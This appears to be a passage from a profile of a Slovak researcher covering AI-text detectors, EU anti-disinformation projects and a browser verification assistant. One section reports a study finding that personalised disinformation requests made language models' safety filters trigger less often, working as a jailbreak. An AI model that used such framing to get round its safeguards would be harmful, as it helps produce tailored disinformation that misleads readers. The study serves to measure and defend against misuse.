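A much larger detector, built on Google's Gemma-2-9b, did best on unfamiliar text, scoring 0.89 on MIX and 0.94 on the SemEval texts. They didn't train a Gemma detector without the new data, so it isn't clear how much of its advantage came from that data and how much from the model's size. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector still wrongly flagged 22% of the human texts in MIX, compared with about 4% of familiar news articles.

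### Evidence from other researchers

Detection across languages has proved difficult in other tests too. In the multilingual contest described in *GenAI Content Detection Task 1* (2025), the best of 27 entries reached a macro F1 of 0.79, and only seven teams beat the baseline of 0.74. The best English entry reached 0.83.

*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, October 2026) tested detectors on Kazakh text. It included none of Macko's detectors, only similar ones. The 3,811 human passages all predate ChatGPT, and nine newer systems produced the machine-generated and partly machine-generated texts. Five public detectors trained on English did very badly, and the worst flagged 81.4% of the human passages. The best statistical detector, with a threshold that kept false alarms to about 1%, caught only half of the machine-generated text from the four main models.

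The most relevant result for Macko's work concerns mDeBERTa, the base of his best detector in 2023. After fine-tuning it on Kazakh, Ozaman got an almost perfect AUC ROC of 0.998. But with the usual threshold of 0.5, the fine-tuned model flagged 7.6% of the human passages and 24.4% of 50-word human excerpts. With a stricter threshold, it caught just 47.1% of passages from KazLLM, a Kazakh-built model whose text wasn't in the training data.

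Ozaman checked 52 passages from the Kazakh human set and judged only 33 valid; most of the rest were broken or incomplete. A simple program that used features such as punctuation and sentence length scored 0.979, which suggests that formatting differences made the texts easier to separate than real submissions would be. Ozaman's improved detector, which uses different thresholds for short and long texts among other changes, flagged 0.9% of human passages. It caught 85.2% of machine-generated text from familiar models and 61.3% from the two Kazakh-built models. Ozaman chose the detector's settings after looking at test results.

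## EU-funded projects and studies on disinformation

KInIT won its first European grant in 2021, for the Central European Digital Media Observatory (CEDMO), in which eight partners from five countries support fact-checking and media-literacy campaigns. KInIT led the work on AI tools for fact-checkers. CEDMO brought the institute into a field where it soon won more European funding. There is no evidence that Macko took part in CEDMO, which is not among the three projects that KInIT lists in his profile.

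In 2022 KInIT started six more EU-funded projects. Half of its European proposals had succeeded, compared with an EU average of 13%, according to KInIT's *2022 Report*. Macko's profile lists two of the six, vera.ai and VIGILANT, along with AI-CODE, which began in 2023. All three belong to Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme for 2021 to 2027.

### Tools for fact-checkers, police and journalists

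vera.ai developed tools to help journalists, fact-checkers and researchers check text, images, video and audio. The project's *Dissemination and Outreach Activities Report* gives a start date of 15 September 2022 and a length of three years plus a six-week extension, so it ended around the end of October 2025. CERTH, a research centre near Thessaloniki, coordinated the 14 partners. Its own share of the funding was €778,750, according to CORDIS's *Desinformation im Internet mit vertrauenswürdigen KI-Lösungen den Kampf ansagen*, a German-language entry in the EU's database of research projects. One of the partners, the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, stressed in DW Innovation's *Completing vera.ai* that this was a research project and that not every result was meant to become a product.

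KInIT worked on analysing text in many languages and on identifying disinformation campaigns and narratives, according to KInIT's *vera.ai*. Macko's own part is unclear. His profile names the project, but he isn't on the project team that KInIT lists. He also isn't an author of two of the project's later technical reports, which KInIT staff reviewed but didn't write. One is *AI-enhanced Verification Tools for Professionals/DBKF final release and integration with AI platforms* by Teyssou, Porcellini and colleagues (2025), and the other is by Apostolidis, Mezaris and colleagues. A set of research papers connects him to vera.ai.

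VIGILANT aimed to give European police specialised tools for investigating disinformation. Many forces had none, and some of the better-equipped ones used commercial products designed to track what people say about brands. The project ran from 1 November 2022 to 31 October 2025 with a budget of €3,725,130, of which the EU paid about 91%, according to the European Commission's *Research projects help combat disinformation ahead of elections* (2024). Researchers at Trinity College Dublin and University College Dublin led it, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New €4 Million Project to Equip European Police Authorities with Advanced Technologies* (2022).

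The partners combined nearly 40 tools on one platform for analysing text, images, video and networks of accounts. In CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, they state that they achieved all their key objectives, including getting police forces to adopt the platform. They don't say how many forces use it or how many investigations it has helped.

KInIT collected and prepared online content for VIGILANT, worked on detecting disinformation automatically, and contributed to the ethical framework. KInIT's *VIGILANT* lists Macko as one of nine team members but doesn't specify each person's work. The ethical questions mattered because police monitoring of online speech can discourage lawful expression. The plan for the framework, in CORDIS's *Vital IntelliGence to Investigate ILlegAl DisiNformaTion*, covered that risk as well as privacy and discrimination in profiling.

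AI-CODE's partners planned six services to help journalists use generative AI responsibly, spot manipulated content and judge how credible a source is, with particular attention to newer platforms such as Mastodon and Bluesky. A small or medium-sized company in Rome coordinates the project, according to CORDIS's *Supporting journalists in a changing media landscape*. *AI CODE*, a page by the Italian partner FBK, lists an EU contribution of €4,969,471.25 and dates of 1 December 2023 to 30 November 2026.

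Macko is also on KInIT's *AI-CODE* team, again as one of nine members. KInIT doesn't specify its own task, but one result is easy to link to him. In their first-year report, *Periodic Reporting for period 1* on CORDIS, the partners say they compared methods for detecting synthetic content in 22 languages. Macko's MultiSocial benchmark, which the project lists among its publications, covers the same number of languages.

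The publication lists are the best evidence of what Macko contributed. CORDIS lists four papers he co-wrote under *vera.ai* and four under *AI-CODE*, and the VIGILANT list has five. Five papers appear under two projects each, so adding the totals would count them twice.

| Paper | vera.ai | VIGILANT | AI-CODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MULTITuDE benchmark | Yes | Yes | |
| IMGTB testing framework | Yes | Yes | |
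| False news articles by language models | Yes | Yes | |
| Personalised disinformation | Yes | | |
| Disguising machine-generated text | | Yes | Yes |
| Authorship after repeated paraphrasing | | Yes | Yes |
| MultiSocial benchmark | | | Yes |
| SemEval-2024 competition entry | | | Yes |

That makes eight different papers, which are all of his ten in the ACL Anthology except the two from 2026. He is first author of three of them, and five of the 12 publications listed for VIGILANT are his. A project may list a paper without having paid for all of the research. In a 2025 paper on making detectors more robust, which isn't in the table, Macko and colleagues thank AI-CODE for partial support, along with the EU's recovery fund and the Slovak Research and Development Agency.

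### The detector in the browser

The Verification Plugin, an extension for the Chrome browser, has more than 140,000 users, up from about 53,000 when the partners planned vera.ai. Developers at the University of Sheffield and the news agency AFP added the Verification Assistant to it. They describe the assistant in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification*, released in March 2026, and credit its detector of machine-generated text to Macko's 2023 work on MULTITuDE.

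A user pastes in the address of a news article or social-media post. The assistant extracts the text, images, videos and links, and sends them to several services at once. It then shows whether fact-checkers have already debunked a similar claim and whether the website has a record of unreliability. For the text itself, it has five tabs:

- topic
- genre (reporting, opinion or satire)
- persuasion techniques
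- subjectivity
- machine-generated text

A gauge on the last tab shows how likely the text is to be machine-generated, as a percentage. The assistant also sorts each sentence into one of four categories, from "highly likely human" to "highly likely machine generated".

The developers report a macro F1 of 0.848 and a weighted F1 of 0.94 for the best detector, and call this high accuracy. Weighted F1 counts each class according to its size, and most test texts in MULTITuDE are machine-generated, so it mostly reflects performance on those texts. Together, the two scores imply an F1 of about 0.97 for machine-generated text and only 0.73 for human text. Fact-checkers will usually be looking at pages that people wrote, so the score for human text is more relevant to them. The same detector labelled 26% of human texts as machine-generated.

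Those scores also come from whole news texts rather than single sentences. Short texts give a detector less evidence, and Ozaman's Kazakh tests showed how badly this can affect false alarms. The developers add that the classifier focuses only on text generated for malicious purposes, but it can't really do this because MULTITuDE's labels record only whether a person or a machine wrote each text, not why.

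Of 72 people surveyed at a fact-checking conference, about 61% said they used the assistant often or very often, and respondents gave it an average satisfaction score of 3.56 out of 5. That score covers the whole assistant, and there is no evidence on whether the detector itself helps users. The developers also watched journalists and fact-checkers try the assistant, and added explanations of what each classifier measures after users asked for clearer results.

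KInIT's synthetic text detection is also among the services built into Truly Media, a platform where teams collect and verify social-media content, according to Tsabouraki's *vera.ai results integrated in Truly Media* (2025). The European Broadcasting Union teaches its members about text tools from Sheffield and KInIT in the video *veraAI Tutorial 4* (2025). Neither source names the people who built the detector.

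### Will language models write false news?

In *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, including Macko, tested whether ten language models would write articles supporting 20 disinformation narratives. All the articles were in English. The team assessed their quality as news articles, whether they agreed with the false narrative or argued against it, and how often the models added safety warnings. They also tested whether detectors could recognise the articles as machine-generated.

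They concluded that language models could write convincing news articles in support of dangerous narratives. vera.ai's partners reported the study as part of their first year's progress in CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. The study came out in November 2023, so the ten models are now several generations old and their individual results are mainly of historical interest. It tested what the models could write, which is a separate question from whether people would believe such articles or whether anyone was publishing them on a large scale.

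The next study, *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (Žugecová, Macko and colleagues, 2025), examined whether newer open and closed models would write false news articles in English tailored to particular readers. Its seven authors included Matúš Mesarčík, an ethics and law specialist at KInIT. Earlier research had looked at disinformation and personalisation separately. One might expect a request that combines the two to trigger a model's safety filter more often, since it is more obviously manipulative.

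Personalisation instead made the filters less likely to activate, so it worked as a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. In most of the models, the filters and disclaimers didn't work properly anyway. The researchers don't claim that personalised articles are more persuasive, but the result is still worrying because a filter should become stricter as a request becomes more harmful.

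The team also examined whether personalisation made the articles harder to detect, and whether language models could reliably judge how well an article was personalised. Reliable models would let researchers evaluate far more articles than people could read, but scores from unreliable ones may reflect the model more than the article.

### How much real disinformation is machine-generated?

Both of those studies used articles generated at researchers' request. In *Beyond Speculation* (2025), Macko and his co-authors instead measured machine-generated text in real disinformation in several languages, and reported that its presence is growing. Nobody has a reliable record of who wrote such texts, so these estimates depend on a detector, whose errors can easily be larger than the amount of machine-generated text it is used to measure.

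Suppose that a share p of the texts is machine-generated. The detector misses a share m of those, and wrongly flags a share f of the human texts. Then

flagged share = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

In the 2025 robustness paper, Macko, Moro and Srba reported that their Gemma-based detector missed 2.6% of machine-generated news articles, 15.7% of social-media posts and 14.1% of the mostly unfamiliar texts in MIX. Its false-alarm rates were 3.8%, 5.2% and 22.2% respectively. The table shows what share of texts a detector with these error rates would flag, using invented true shares of machine-generated text. None of these figures are results from *Beyond Speculation*.

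| Kind of text | Flagged if 0% is machine-generated | If 2% is | If 10% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar news | 3.8% | 5.7% | 13.2% |
| Familiar social-media posts | 5.2% | 6.8% | 13.1% |
| Mostly unfamiliar text | 22.2% | 23.5% | 28.6% |

With unfamiliar text and a true share of 2%, the flagged share is almost 12 times too high. Researchers can correct for this by rearranging the formula:

p = (flagged share − f) / (1 − m − f)

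But the correction is accurate only if the error rates are. If the detector flags 23.5% of texts, a false-alarm rate of 22.2% gives a corrected estimate of 2%, but if the true rate is 20%, the estimate should be 5.3%. Real disinformation covers many topics, platforms and languages, so it is probably closer to unfamiliar text than to the news articles in a benchmark.

A trend is easier to measure than a level because, as long as the error rates stay the same, false alarms affect every year and a rise in the flagged share means a real rise. The flagged share would even understate that rise. In the last row of the table, the true share goes up by eight percentage points and the flagged share by only about five.

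However, the error rates may change over time. New language models can be harder to detect, which would hide some of the growth in machine-written disinformation. More people also use software to translate or correct their own writing, and if a detector flags these texts, the results could show growth in machine-written disinformation when people still wrote most of the text. Nearly all texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 were written by people, so they are a useful check because almost anything flagged among them is a false alarm. The check is weaker if later texts come from different platforms or cover different topics.

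The direction of the finding is therefore more reliable than any exact percentage. Growth in machine-generated disinformation also doesn't show that people who write disinformation use AI more than other writers do, since machine-generated text has become more common elsewhere too. Showing that would require a comparison with ordinary texts from the same places and dates.

### Views on misuse and authorship

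Macko gave an invited talk, *Positive and Negative Aspects of Large Language Models in Tackling Online Disinformation*, at the symposium *Truth is in the Eyes of the Machines* on 9 May 2025. His research involves both aspects, since his best detectors are themselves language models. His published opinions all appear in co-authored papers, so they are joint positions.

The study of personalised disinformation makes the clearest demand, calling for stronger safety filters and disclaimers. It says developers and providers must urgently address the way personalisation weakens these safeguards.

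Macko, Moro and Srba go further in the robustness paper, arguing that people should consider AI-generated text less credible than human writing, mainly because it is quick and easy to produce and may contain unintended falsehoods. They also say that labelling potentially harmful content as AI-generated can reduce its effect on people, but they cite no experiment for this.

The argument about credibility seems too broad. A journalist might use a language model to polish an accurate article, and people write plenty of disinformation without help. The argument is more convincing as a reason to check a text further, which is roughly how the Verification Assistant uses detection, as one signal among several. Wrongly labelling a text as machine-generated could also do harm by casting doubt on something a person wrote.

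*A Ship of Theseus* (Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2024), another paper Macko co-wrote, examines texts that language models paraphrased repeatedly. Programs that identify authors did worse with each round, and the decline closely followed how far the text had moved from its original author's style. Macko and his colleagues argue that the meaning of authorship therefore needs rethinking. It may not be possible to label a heavily paraphrased text as simply human or machine-written.
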